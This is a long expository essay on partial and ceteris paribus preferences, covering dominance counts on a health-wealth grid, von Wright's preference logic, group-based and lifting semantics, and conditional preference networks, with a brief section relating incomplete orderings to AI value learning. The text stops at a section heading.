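# Partial preferences and "other things being equal": comparing outcomes without a complete ranking

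## Outcomes, orderings and how far "more is better" reaches

An other-things-equal comparison, or ceteris paribus preference, ranks two outcomes that differ only in the feature it names. Two examples are "better health is better than worse health, if nothing else changes" and "more money is better than less, if nothing else changes". People make such judgements quickly and rarely disagree about them, and logicians, economists and computer scientists have all built theories on them. Logicians' work on them goes back at least to Sören Halldén's 1957 book *On the Logic of "Better"*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) treats as the usual starting point for the formal study of preference.

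These judgements seem safe because they require no exchange rate between goods. People can agree that a healthier life on the same income is better without knowing how many years of healthy life a doubled income is worth, even if they would trade health for money at very different rates.

This safety limits which outcomes the judgements can compare. If one outcome has more health and the other more money, neither judgement applies. Each is a partial preference, a single judgement that ranks some outcomes but not the rest. Someone who collects many of them usually ends up with an incomplete ordering, in which some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. Much of the theory concerns how many pairs are left unranked and what a person would have to add to rank them.

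### The vocabulary of orderings

An outcome is a full description of how things turn out. Philosophers often use possible worlds as outcomes. Computer scientists tend to build an outcome from a list of attributes with a value for each. *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* (Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani, 2014) describes this set-up among others. In this section's running example, an outcome is a pair of numbers, so (2,1) means health at level 2 and wealth at level 1.

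The basic relation is "at least as good as", with the symbol ≿. The other terms build on it.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | x ≿ y: x is at least as good as y | (2,1) ≿ (1,1) |
| Strict preference | x ≿ y but not y ≿ x, or x ≻ y for short | (2,1) ≻ (1,1), for someone who wants more health |
| Indifference | Both x ≿ y and y ≿ x, or x ~ y for short | One ten-pound note and two fives, for most people |
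| Incomparability | Neither x ≿ y nor y ≿ x | (2,1) and (1,2), for someone who has judged only that more is better |
| Preorder | Every outcome is at least as good as itself, and x ≿ y with y ≿ z gives x ≿ z (transitivity) | (2,2) ≿ (2,1) and (2,1) ≿ (1,1), so (2,2) ≿ (1,1) |
| Partial order | A preorder in which no two different outcomes tie | "Has at least as much health and at least as much wealth" |
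| Completeness | For every pair, x ≿ y or y ≿ x | "Has at least as much health", which ranks any two outcomes, some of them as ties |
| Completion | A complete ordering that keeps every ranking of an incomplete one | Ranking by health plus wealth |
| Utility function | One number for each outcome, higher for better | u = health + wealth, which gives (2,2) a 4 and (1,1) a 2 |

The definitions of strict preference and indifference follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). (That entry also uses the phrase "partial preferences", but for something else: a person's preferences in one respect, such as the cost of a building or its looks.)

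Pigozzi and colleagues distinguish indifference from incomparability, which are easy to confuse because the person has no favourite in either case. The distinction affects what we can infer. Indifference ranks two outcomes as equal, so if x is as good as y, and y is better than z, then x is better than z. This inference fails when x and y are incomparable. For example, if all anyone has said is that more is better, then (0,3) and (2,1) are incomparable and (2,1) is better than (1,1), but no ranking of (0,3) and (1,1) follows.

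The difference between a preorder and a partial order matters less. Suppose outcomes also record the colour of the front door, and the person does not care about it. Then two outcomes that differ only in that colour are tied but not identical, so the ordering is a preorder but not a partial order. The entry *preorder* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, explains that treating all tied outcomes as one turns any preorder into a partial order.

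An incomplete ordering usually has many completions, which rank some outcomes differently. "More of either is better" can be completed by ranking outcomes by the sum of health and wealth, or by health first, with wealth used only to break ties. The sum puts (1,3) above (3,0), and the health-first rule reverses them. Multiplying health by wealth does not give a completion, because it scores both (0,1) and (0,3) as zero, whereas the original judgement ranks (0,3) higher.

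A utility function has the same problem. When an ordering is complete, a utility function can match it exactly, with u(x) greater than u(y) if and only if x is strictly better than y. When an ordering is incomplete, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that u(x) is still greater than u(y) whenever x is strictly better than y, but a higher number no longer proves a preference. For example, the sum gives (1,3) a 4 and (3,0) a 3, although "more is better" doesn't rank either outcome above the other.

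### Two goods and sixteen outcomes

Let health and wealth each take the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. That makes 16 outcomes and 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs of outcomes. Suppose a person accepts that more health is better at any fixed level of wealth, and that more wealth is better at any fixed level of health.

These judgements rank 48 pairs directly. Fixing wealth at one of its four levels leaves four outcomes, which form six pairs, and health ranks all six. The four wealth levels therefore give 24 pairs, and fixing health instead gives another 24.

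The other 72 pairs differ in both goods, and transitivity ranks some of them. Nobody has compared (1,1) with (2,2) directly. But (2,1) is better than (1,1), because only health has changed, and (2,2) is better than (2,1), because only wealth has changed, so (2,2) is better than (1,1). The same two steps rank any pair in which one outcome has more of both goods. They do not rank (2,1) against (1,2). Both are worse than (2,2) and better than (1,1), but no chain of improvements leads from one to the other.

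Transitivity ranks half of the 72 pairs. There are six ways to pick two different health levels and six ways to pick two different wealth levels, which makes 36 combinations. Each combination produces one pair in which the higher health goes with the higher wealth and one in which it goes with the lower. Transitivity ranks only the first, so it adds 36 rankings and leaves 36 pairs unranked.

The view from a single outcome may make this easier to see. This is how the other fifteen stand to (2,1):

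| | Wealth 0 | Wealth 1 | Wealth 2 | Wealth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health 3 | unranked | better | better | better |
| Health 2 | worse | (2,1) | better | better |
| Health 1 | worse | worse | unranked | unranked |
| Health 0 | worse | worse | unranked | unranked |

In all 84 ranked pairs, one outcome dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Without an exchange rate between goods, only pairs like these can be ranked. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) prove this in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* for rankings by weighted average, where the weights are zero or more and add up to one. If x has at least as much of every good as y, no choice of weights can put y ahead. Conversely, if no choice of weights can put y ahead, then y is not ahead when any single good gets all the weight, so x has at least as much of each good.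 They also point out that dominance does not depend on the units. Measuring wealth in dollars or in the logarithm of dollars changes the averages but not which outcomes dominate which.

So the 36 unranked pairs are exactly the trade-offs. Some are easy to judge. Most people would have a view on (3,0) against (2,3), where giving up one level of health gains three levels of wealth. That view may well be right, but it is a further judgement about how to weigh health against wealth, and it doesn't follow from "more is better".

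The judgements rank 84 of the 120 pairs, or 70%, but this figure overstates how useful the method is. Part of it comes from the coarse scale, on which many pairs have the same level of one good. With k levels for each good, the ranked share is (k + 3) / (2k + 2), which is 70% for four levels, 59% for ten and 51% for a hundred, and approaches one half as the scale gets finer. The count also includes pairs that nobody would ever have to choose between. A person who has three units to divide between health and wealth can choose (3,0), (2,1), (1,2) or (0,3), and the judgements rank none of the six pairs among those options.

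### Adding more goods

The limit of one half is the two-good case of a general rule. Suppose the amounts of d goods vary continuously and independently, and two outcomes x and y are drawn at random. Exact ties have probability zero, so x has more of any given good than y with probability 1/2. To dominate y, x must have more of all d goods, which has probability (1/2)^d. Since y is equally likely to dominate x, the probability that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^d, or 2^(1−d). Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, derive the same figure for engineering problems with many objectives.

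The four-level grid extends to more goods in the same way, and we can again count separately the pairs of outcomes ranked directly by the judgements and those whose ranking also requires transitivity.

| Number of goods | Continuous goods: chance of a ranking | Four-level grid: share of pairs ranked | Four-level grid: share ranked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 70% | 40% |
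| 3 | 1/4 | 46% | 14% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 19% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1/512 | 1.8% | 0.003% |

The values in the last column fall fastest. With ten goods, two randomly chosen outcomes almost never differ in just one good, so nearly all the pairs that can still be ranked are ranked through transitivity.

Real goods are not independent, which can make many more outcomes comparable. Allmendinger and colleagues note that positive correlation between the objectives makes dominance more likely and negative correlation makes it less likely. In Foster and colleagues' data from the 2004 Human Development Index, which scores 177 countries on health, education and income, one country dominates the other in 69.8% of the 15,576 pairs. If the scores were independent, the expected share would be 25%. Countries where people live longer also tend to have more schooling and higher incomes, so the three scores usually rank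 two countries in the same order. A later article by Foster, McGillivray and Seth, *Composite Indices*, relates the share of such robust comparisons to the statistical association between the components.

Even when components are correlated, however, dominance ranks few pairs on the longer lists. The 2008 Index of Economic Freedom has ten components, and only 6.5% of its country pairs show dominance. Foster and colleagues report 1.5% for the ten-part version of the same year's Environmental Performance Index. Both figures are higher than the 0.2% expected if the components were independent, but more than nine pairs in ten remain unranked.

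Among the top ten countries in the Human Development Index, only 4 of the 45 pairs show dominance. Ireland scores 0.006 above Canada on the overall index, and Australia scores above Sweden by the same margin. Australia is ahead of Sweden on all three components, but Canada beats Ireland on health, so moving a little weight from education and income to health puts Canada in front. Foster and colleagues attribute the scarcity of dominance at the top to how close those countries are to one another. People who have already discarded their bad options are likely to find, similarly, that choosing among the rest mostly involves trade-offs.

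With more outcomes, it is more likely that at least one dominates another, but relatively few extra goods offset this effect. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) takes n random points in a cube with d dimensions, one for each good, and asks when dominance disappears. The threshold is d = (2 / log 2) × log n, or about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of n. Well above it, almost surely no point dominates any other. There are about n² ordered pairs of points, and the first point in each pair dominates the second with probability 2^(−d), so the expected number of dominating pairs falls to about one when 2^d equals n². That happens at about 20 goods for a thousand outcomes and about 40 for a million.

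Experiments by Allmendinger and colleagues are consistent with this. They generated random test problems with 1,024 candidate solutions each and counted the solutions that no other solution dominates. With two objectives, these made up less than 5% of the candidates. With seven objectives they made up about half, and with twenty they made up more than 99%, so choosing only among undominated solutions would rule out almost none of the candidates.

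### Why this matters for value learning

Value learning is the attempt to infer from people's statements, choices or behaviour what an AI system should aim at. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the judgement "the more people smile, the better the world is" in *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited*, a model he has since replaced. In his formal version, the judgement compares two worlds only if every other relevant variable is the same in both, and he aims to extend it to a utility function over all worlds. On the coarse grid with ten goods, a single judgement like this ranks only one pair of outcomes in 349,525. A person facing one decision often doesn't need a complete ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who prefers one of five objects to the other four never has to rank the four. But a system that must choose among all outcomes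 will usually face options that differ in many features at once, and many of these will involve trade-offs. It needs a way to tell how much of one good is worth how much of another, which no collection of "more is better" judgements provides. Unless someone supplies that information deliberately, it will come from whatever formula the designers happened to use to fill the gaps.

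## What "other things being equal" holds fixed

On a grid of health and wealth, "if nothing else changes" has an obvious meaning, because only one other thing could change. Most preferences don't come with a grid. For example, someone who says they prefer a raincoat to an umbrella hasn't mentioned the boots, the temperature, the colour of the coat or anything else about the day. To use this preference to compare two outcomes, we need to know which of those other things must be the same in both. Logicians have proposed several answers, and the choice among them affects which outcomes the preference ranks.

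### Von Wright's principles

In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright studied preferences between statements rather than between whole outcomes. A statement like "I have my raincoat" is true in many outcomes, so a preference between two statements needs interpreting. Von Wright followed Halldén's 1957 book in reading p > q ("p is better than q") as a preference for p-without-q over q-without-p. This comparison excludes outcomes with both or neither. He explained such preferences in terms of changes. For example, someone who prefers having a raincoat to having an umbrella would rather lose the umbrella if they have both, and would rather gain the raincoat if they have neither.

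The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five principles behind his system. The table gives the one about "or" in a simplified form.

| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | If p > q, then not q > p |
| Transitivity | If p > q and q > r, then p > r |
| Expansion | p > q exactly when (p and not q) > (q and not p) |
| Distribution over "or" | p > (q or r) exactly when p > q and p > r, and likewise for "or" on the left |
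| Amplification | p > q exactly when (p and r) > (q and r) and (p and not r) > (q and not r), for any r that appears in neither p nor q |

Amplification is the "other things being equal" clause. Let r be "I have my boots". Preferring the raincoat to the umbrella then means preferring the raincoat with boots to the umbrella with boots, and the raincoat without boots to the umbrella without boots. The preference doesn't cover a raincoat without boots versus an umbrella with them. Repeating this for every unrelated r leaves only pairs of outcomes that agree on everything except p and q.

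This example illustrates a consequence described in the encyclopedia. Let p be "I am healthy" and q be "I am in debt", and suppose someone prefers being healthy to not being healthy (p > not-p) and not being in debt to being in debt (not-q > q).

1. Amplifying the first preference with q shows that healthy beats unhealthy among outcomes with debt, and also among outcomes without it.
2. Amplifying the second with p shows that no debt beats debt among healthy outcomes, and also among unhealthy ones.
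3. So healthy without debt beats healthy with debt (step 2), which beats unhealthy with debt (step 1).
4. By transitivity, healthy without debt beats unhealthy with debt. By expansion, that is p > q.

This is the argument used to rank (2,2) above (1,1) on the grid, and it has the same limit. It does not show whether being healthy and in debt is better or worse than being unhealthy and solvent.

Normally we can replace a variable in a logical law with any statement and the law still holds, but if we allow this for amplification, nobody can prefer anything to anything. Suppose r is "it is raining or it is not", which is always true. The second half of amplification then compares (p and not r) with (q and not r). Both are contradictions, and if logically equivalent statements are interchangeable, they are the same contradiction. So whenever p > q, a contradiction is better than itself, which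 asymmetry rules out. According to the encyclopedia, this is why many later systems keep versions of the other four principles but not amplification.

Von Wright avoids the problem by restricting r to simple statements that occur in neither p nor q. This blocks the proof, but it also assumes that r can be true or false whether or not p and q are true, which often isn't the case for real features.

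### Comparing only within groups

Von Wright gave rules for rewriting formulas but said little about what makes a preference statement true. A modal logic from van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, fills the gap. (Modal logics add operators such as "in some better outcome" to ordinary logic.) It starts from a set of outcomes and a preorder ≿. We then choose a set of statements, Γ, to hold fixed, and put two outcomes in the same group if they agree on every statement in Γ. Only comparisons within a group count:

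x ≿_Γ y if and only if x ≿ y, and x and y agree on every statement in Γ.

Take the raincoat example, which Seligman and Girard (2011), in *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning*, credit to von Wright. There are four outcomes, and suppose a person ranks them in this order:

1. raincoat and boots
2. umbrella and boots
3. raincoat, no boots
4. umbrella, no boots

If Γ is empty, all four outcomes are in one group, and the person's preference for an umbrella with boots over a raincoat without them is a counterexample to "raincoats are better". If Γ contains "I have my boots", the outcomes with boots form one group and those without form another, and the person prefers the raincoat in both. They still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them, but this doesn't count against the statement because the two outcomes are in different groups.

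Γ doesn't have to contain everything. Van Benthem and colleagues use the same device to define a Nash equilibrium, a situation in a game where no player can do better by changing only their own move. For each player, Γ contains the other players' moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to confess. Both would be better off if both stayed silent, but neither player's comparison includes that outcome because the other player's move would also have to change.

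When Γ is finite, the new operators are only a convenience. With n statements there are at most 2^n groups, so a long enough formula can cover each group in turn without referring to Γ. Van Benthem and colleagues also give a complete set of axioms for this case. Seligman and Girard object that the finite case is the unusual one. The list of "all other things" has no obvious end, and von Wright's rule fixes every simple statement that doesn't appear in p or q.

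They show that in the infinite case, the full logic has no finitary proof system that captures everything that follows from an infinite set of premises. Adapted to strict preference, their argument uses an infinite list of claims: each simple statement is true here and in every better outcome; some better outcome exists; and no better outcome agrees with this one on all the simple statements. Together, these claims are contradictory. But any finite selection from the list is consistent, because it leaves out some simple statement on which a better outcome could differ. Since a proof uses only finitely many premises, no proof can derive the contradiction. I expect this to matter little for a system with a fixed list of features, though it means that someone must write the list.

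### From ranking outcomes to ranking statements

The raincoat example also relied on a second choice, which was to count the raincoat as better in a group only if every raincoat outcome there beat every umbrella outcome. Logicians call the step from ranked outcomes to ranked statements "lifting", and van Benthem and colleagues define eight ways to do it. One of them requires only that, for each umbrella outcome, some raincoat outcome beats it.

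Three people with different rankings show how much depends on this. R and U stand for raincoat and umbrella, and + means "with boots".

| Ranking, best first | Every R beats every U | For each U, some R beats it | Every R beats every U, boots fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R+, R, U+, U | yes | yes | yes |
| R+, U+, R, U | no | yes | yes |
| R+, U+, U, R | no | yes | no |

The third person likes the raincoat only with boots. Under the "some" rule, this still counts as a preference for raincoats, because wearing both is the best outcome. That is sensible if the person can also choose whether to wear boots, but it's bad advice if the boots are unavailable.

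The lifting rule also determines whether von Wright's principle about "or" holds. It holds under the "every" rule, where van Benthem and colleagues derive it as a theorem, but fails under the "some" rule. Under that rule, "a week in Rome or a week of dental surgery" beats a week at home because Rome does, but it doesn't follow that dental surgery does. In *Fundamental axioms for preference relations* (1968), Bengt Hansson argued that principles of this kind have consequences too peculiar to fit the intended meaning of preference, and that they hold only in very restricted contexts, if ever. I think part of this dispute comes from people interpreting "or" differently.

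The "every" rule has a worse problem when nothing is fixed. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, give the example of someone who thinks high-paying jobs are at least as good as low-paying ones, and jobs with short hours at least as good as jobs with long hours. If these judgements apply to every pair of jobs, the first implies that a high-paying job with long hours is at least as good as a low-paying job with short hours. The second implies the reverse, so the two jobs must be equally good.

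They prove that this happens with any number of such judgements, leaving only three grades: outcomes that meet every criterion, outcomes that meet none, and all the rest, which are tied. With ten independent yes-or-no criteria, 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations fall in the middle grade. This is worse than leaving the trade-offs unranked, because the person can't later add that pay matters more than hours without contradicting what they have already said. Holding the other features fixed removes the problem, since neither judgement then compares the two jobs.

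These logics are limited as tools for studying incomplete orderings. Doyle and Wellman assume that the underlying ranking of outcomes is complete, although they treat it as an ideal that nobody could write out in full. Van Benthem and colleagues don't require completeness in general, but they prove that without it their basic language can't express "every p-outcome beats every q-outcome". The formula that expresses this on a complete ordering means "no q-outcome is at least as good as any p-outcome". If every p-outcome is incomparable with every q-outcome, both that formula and its reverse are true, so the person would count as preferring p to q and q to p.

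Both accounts usually describe someone who has a complete ranking but has stated only part of it. That may be true for some people and some outcomes, but the logic gives no reason to believe it.

### Goals as preferences

Doyle and Wellman came to this subject from planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing sequences of actions. Planning programs traditionally receive goals, which are statements to make true. A goal alone doesn't specify how much to sacrifice for it, or what to do when it conflicts with another goal. From 1991, they worked on connecting goals to the preferences of decision theory, and their 1994 paper grew out of that work.

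We can treat a goal as the claim that a statement p is at least as good as its negation, other things being equal. "Have a clean kitchen" then means that a clean kitchen is at least as good as a dirty one when everything else matches, not that it is worth missing a flight for. In the simplest version, "everything else" means the other attributes in a list. In the general version, the features that must match can depend on the context. The definition by van Benthem and colleagues builds on this idea.

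Doyle and Wellman show that the parts of a goal need not be goals themselves, using an example with four outcomes in which "p and q" qualifies as a goal but neither p nor q does. Shoes fit this pattern, since wearing both is best, wearing none is second best, and wearing only one is worse than either. "Wear both shoes" is a goal under the definition, but "wear the left shoe" isn't, because when the right shoe is off, it is better to leave the left one off too. A planner that treats each shoe as a separate goal, and can find only one, will leave its user worse off than doing nothing would. McGeachie and Doyle later developed algorithms that convert sets of other-things-equal preferences over yes-or-no features into utility functions.

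### Equal or normal

In everyday speech, "other things being equal" often means something closer to "normally". Van Benthem and colleagues distinguish this meaning from the literal one with the example of someone who prefers red wine to white, except with fish. Fish is a defeater, a circumstance that cancels the preference.

On the "normal" reading, the preference for red wine over white covers only outcomes without fish, and it is true if red is better than white in those. On the "equal" reading, we hold fixed whether the meal is fish, and red must be better both with fish and without it. Red is worse with fish, so the preference is false on this reading. When a finite list of statements describes what is normal, the "equal" reading is roughly a set of "normal" readings joined by "and", one for the normal circumstances and one for each way of departing from them.

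New information also affects the two readings differently. Under the "normal" reading, learning that dinner is fish makes the preference unusable. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when a new premise can remove a conclusion in this way. Under the "equal" reading, fixing an extra feature splits the groups into smaller ones. This leaves fewer pairs to check, so a preference that was true under the "every" rule stays true.

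The "normal" reading needs a list of normal conditions, which the logic doesn't supply. The list may be infinite, or nobody may know all of it. The "equal" reading doesn't need that list, but it requires the preference to hold within every group of outcomes that are otherwise alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who prefers red wine to white, but not when only the red is poisonous. Holding fixed whether the wine is poisonous rightly excludes the comparison of poisoned red with safe white, but it still requires comparing poisoned red with poisoned white. If he doesn't care about the colour of poisoned wine, he has no strict preference between those two, so "red is better than white, other things being equal" comes out false.

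Very few ordinary preferences hold in every possible background. Conditional preference networks address this by letting a preference depend on the background.

### The list of features decides the comparison

Suppose we have settled on the "equal" reading and the "every" rule. The result still depends on how we describe the outcomes.

In the grid of sixteen outcomes, "more health is better, other things being equal" holds wealth fixed and leaves (2,1) and (1,2) unranked. We could describe the same outcomes by health and by the total of health and wealth without losing information, since wealth is the total minus health. The judgement would then hold the total fixed. It would rank (2,1) above (1,2), because both have a total of 3 and (2,1) has more health. It would no longer compare (2,1) with (1,1), because their totals differ. What was a safe judgement would now be a trade-off that favours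 more health even when wealth falls by the same amount. We fix wealth because we know what people usually mean, but logic alone gives no reason to prefer it to the total.

Listing too many features causes a different failure. If the list includes how wet the person gets, holding that fixed removes the main reason to prefer the raincoat. If the list is so detailed that no group contains both a raincoat outcome and an umbrella outcome, then "every raincoat outcome beats every umbrella outcome" is true in each group because there are no counterexamples, and so is the reverse claim.

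Under von Wright's rule, the list also changes with the wording, because he fixes whatever the two statements don't mention. The person in the example prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, but it doesn't follow that they prefer a raincoat without boots to an umbrella. The second comparison mentions boots, so boots are no longer fixed, and the person prefers an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them. Van Benthem and colleagues find that transitivity can fail for a similar reason when Γ changes between comparisons. Their remedy is to write Γ into each formula, which is clumsy but makes any change to the list visible. Armstrong's definition of a partial preference also requires choosing what to hold fixed when sorting variables into foreground and background.

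Liu (2013), in *New Logical Perspectives on Ceteris Paribus Preference*, argues that a plain set like Γ has too little structure. Her example is Bob, who is choosing between a cheap hotel and one close to his workshop. He prefers the cheap one because cost matters more to him. Then he realises that a swimming pool matters more to him than either cost or distance, and switches to the other hotel. Liu represents the context as a ranked list of considerations, so that adding "pool" at the top explains the change.

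The example does show how one new feature can reverse a preference. But I don't think the ranked list is a better account of "other things being equal", because other things weren't equal between Bob's hotels. They differed in both price and distance, so he needed an order of priority to choose between them. Other-things-equal judgements don't require this extra information about trade-offs.

### Features that cannot vary alone

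We can hold everything else fixed only if the feature can change independently. Doyle and Wellman give an example where it can't. Height is tall, medium or short, and weight is thin, trim or fat, but in this population people are short exactly when they are fat. That leaves five kinds of people: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. Suppose taller is better and thinner is better, other things being equal.

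Five outcomes make ten pairs. The judgements rank four pairs directly, and transitivity adds tall-and-thin over medium-and-trim. Tall-and-trim against medium-and-thin is an ordinary trade-off. The remaining four pairs all involve short-and-fat, which is worst on both counts but still unranked against the others. No other outcome shares its height or weight, so no single change leads from it to another outcome. On the full grid, a chain of single changes connected every dominated outcome to the outcomes that dominate it, but here the intermediate outcomes that would connect short-and-fat to the others are missing.

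One repair, which Doyle and Wellman mention, is to add fictitious outcomes. If we allow people who are short and trim, then tall-and-trim is preferred to short-and-trim, which is preferred to short-and-fat. This requires judgements about things that can't happen, and people may have no settled view on those or may picture something else without saying so.

Sven Ove Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) replaces complete possible worlds with "contextually complete" alternatives, which settle only the questions under discussion. Formally, there must be at least two alternatives, each must be consistent, and if one contains a sentence, every other must contain that sentence or its negation. For a choice of dining table, an alternative might settle shape, wood and price but leave out the weather.

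*What is ceteris paribus preference?* also adjusts von Wright's expansion principle, under which "p is better than q" compares p-without-q with q-without-p. The paper usually keeps this comparison, but not when q follows from p, because p-without-q is then impossible. For example, if p is "a holiday in Rome" and q is "a holiday", p cannot happen without q. The paper then leaves p as it stands, so the comparison is between a holiday in Rome and a holiday somewhere else.

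Hansson mainly changes which pairs of alternatives are compared. He introduces a function that selects the relevant pairs, and p is at least as good as q if the p-alternative is at least as good as the q-alternative in every selected pair. The function can select only pairs that match in all other features, but he suggests that it could instead use a measure of similarity to select pairs that are as alike as possible, even if they don't match exactly.

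This works well in the example of height and weight. If trim is closer to fat than thin is, the medium person most similar to short-and-fat is medium-and-trim. "Medium is better than short" then ranks medium-and-trim above short-and-fat, and transitivity places the other three outcomes above short-and-fat too. This restores all four missing rankings and leaves the real trade-off undecided.

Comparing the most similar pairs available works for height and weight because both happen to favour the same option. Imagine instead a town where every large flat is expensive and every small flat is cheap. People readily agree that, other things being equal, a larger flat is better and a cheaper flat is better. If other things must match exactly, neither judgement compares a large flat with a small one. If we compare the most similar pairs, the first judgement favours the large, expensive flat and the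 second favours the small, cheap one. At most one of these can be a correct strict preference, even though each judgement looked safe because it seemed to avoid the trade-off between space and money.

Small differences can also add up. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, a chapter of his book *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001), Hansson recalls telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant any round table compared with any square table that doesn't differ significantly in height, wood, finish or price. If a $10 difference isn't significant, a round table is better than a square one that costs $10 less, an oak table is better than a pine one that costs $10 less, and so on. After ten such improvements, the final table is, by transitivity, better than the first, which is $100 cheaper. Someone who made all ten judgements may agree with that, but none of them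 was about spending $100 more.

We have to choose the similarity measure. To say whether a square oak table at $300 is more like a round oak table at $350 or a round pine table at $300, we have to decide whether the difference between oak and pine is larger than a $50 difference in price. This judgement is about how different the tables are, not how good they are, so it isn't quite an exchange rate between goods. But it still compares wood with money, and that comparison isn't part of the statement "a round table is better than a square one".

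## Preferences that depend on the background

A preference for red wine over white, except with fish, is clear and sensible, but it fails as an other-things-equal comparison. One way to handle such a preference is to record which features it depends on and replace the single judgement with a small table that has a line for each relevant background.

### When the background makes no difference

Decision analysts have a name for preferences that need no such table. Divide the features of an outcome into a group X and the remaining features Y. X is preferentially independent of Y if people rank the values of X in the same way whatever Y is:

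x₁y₁ ≿ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≿ x₂y₂, for all values x₁ and x₂ of X and all values y₁ and y₂ of Y.

On the grid of health and wealth, health is preferentially independent of wealth because more health is better at every level of wealth. This requires only that the direction of the preference stay the same, so health could still matter far more to the rich than to the poor.

Independence commonly fails in these situations:

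- **Complements.** An ink cartridge is better than no cartridge for someone who owns the right printer. For anyone else the two are equally good.
- **Saturation.** An extra blanket improves a cold night but makes no difference if the heating is on.
- **Changes of sign.** Ten degrees warmer is better in January and worse in July.

Saturation violates independence only when it depends on a second feature. If a tenth pair of socks adds nothing to nine, whatever else is true, then nine and ten pairs are tied and independence holds. With the blanket, whether there is a tie depends on the heating.

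Having the cartridge or the blanket is always at least as good as not having it, so a weaker judgement still holds for both. No such judgement holds for temperature, because any unconditional statement about warmth will be wrong for part of the year.

The remedy is to make independence conditional. X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given Z = z if the equivalence above holds whenever the other features Z have the value z. For example, a diner's preference between red and white wine may depend on the main dish, but not on the dessert once the main dish is fixed.

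### Conditional preference networks

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (1999), in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, turned this idea into a way of storing preferences, the conditional preference network or CP-net. Building one takes three steps:

1. List the variables that describe an outcome, such as dish and wine.
2. For each variable, ask which other variables affect the person's preference over its values. These are its parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the variable.
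3. For each combination of the parents' values, ask the person to rank the variable's own values. The answers form its conditional preference table.

Each line of a table is a conditional other-things-equal comparison. For example, "with fish, white over red" applies to any two meals that both include fish and differ only in the wine.

The tables can be much shorter than a list of outcomes. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 outcomes, but if no variable has more than two parents and the arrows never form a cycle, the tables need at most 35 lines in total.

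To compare two outcomes, we start from the one we suspect is worse and change one variable at a time. Each change must be an improvement according to that variable's table, given the current values of its parents. If a sequence of such changes leads to the other outcome, that outcome is better.

The longer journal version, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues' *CP-nets* (2004), proves that this method finds every preference the tables imply, provided the net is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows returns to its starting point. Suppose no sequence of improvements leads from y to x. Then some complete ranking respects every sequence of improvements and still puts y above x. This ranking agrees with every line of every table, so the tables can't imply that x is better. The ordering produced by an acyclic net therefore contains exactly the comparisons on which all its completions agree.

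### Four meals

Suppose a diner unconditionally prefers meat to fish and red wine to white. The net has two variables and no arrow between them. Meat with red is the best meal and fish with white is the worst. Meat with white and fish with red are unranked relative to each other, like (2,1) and (1,2) on the grid.

Now let the wine preference depend on the dish, so that the diner prefers red with meat and white with fish. The diner still prefers meat to fish, whichever wine is served. The four meals now form a single chain, from meat with red at the top to fish with red at the bottom.

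| Better meal | Worse meal | Line that ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| Meat, red | Meat, white | With meat, red over white |
| Meat, white | Fish, white | Meat over fish |
| Fish, white | Fish, red | With fish, white over red |

The conditional preference here ranks all six pairs of meals, while the unconditional one ranks five, even though a conditional preference looks like a weaker commitment. In both nets, the tables rank four pairs directly. In the conditional net, three of those pairs happen to form a chain through all four meals, which also ranks the other two pairs.

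The middle row ranks meat with white wine, the preferred dish with the wrong wine, above fish with white wine, the less preferred dish with the right wine. The net therefore gives the dish priority over the wine, which the diner never said. Boutilier and colleagues describe this as somewhat surprising, and find that parents' preferences in general take priority over their children's.

The priority arises because white wine is wrong with meat and right with fish. Replacing fish with meat while keeping the white wine makes the wine unsuitable, but in the net this is a change in only one variable. "Meat over fish, whatever the wine" therefore ranks steak with white wine above sole with white wine. A diner who agreed to that statement while imagining each dish with its usual wine was comparing meat and red with fish and white, and may not prefer the steak when both dishes come with white.

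We can remove the priority by describing the same meals with two variables, the dish and whether the wine suits it. The diner prefers a suitable wine to an unsuitable one. "Meat over fish, other things being equal" now holds suitability fixed, so it ranks meat with red above fish with white, and meat with white above fish with red. It no longer ranks meat with white against fish with white, because that choice is now a trade-off between the preferred dish and the suitable wine. Both descriptions fit "I prefer meat to fish", so whoever builds the net should ask about the mismatched meals before choosing one.

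The priority has limits in longer nets. Boutilier and colleagues add a soup course to the dinner. The diner prefers a meat main to a fish main. They want fish soup before a meat main and vegetable soup before a fish main. They want white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. These preferences rank 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners, whereas three unconditional preferences would rank 19.

The remaining pair is a meat main with vegetable soup and white wine, against a fish main with vegetable soup and red wine. The meat dinner has the wrong soup and the wrong wine, and the fish dinner has only the wrong main. The net doesn't determine whether two wrong choices lower down outweigh one at the top, but a lexicographic preference model would. *Preference Reasoning Under Partial Alternatives* (Huelsman, 2024) defines such a model as one that ranks the attributes by importance and compares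 two outcomes on the most important attribute where they differ. If the main course were the most important, the meat dinner would rank higher.

### When each choice depends on the other

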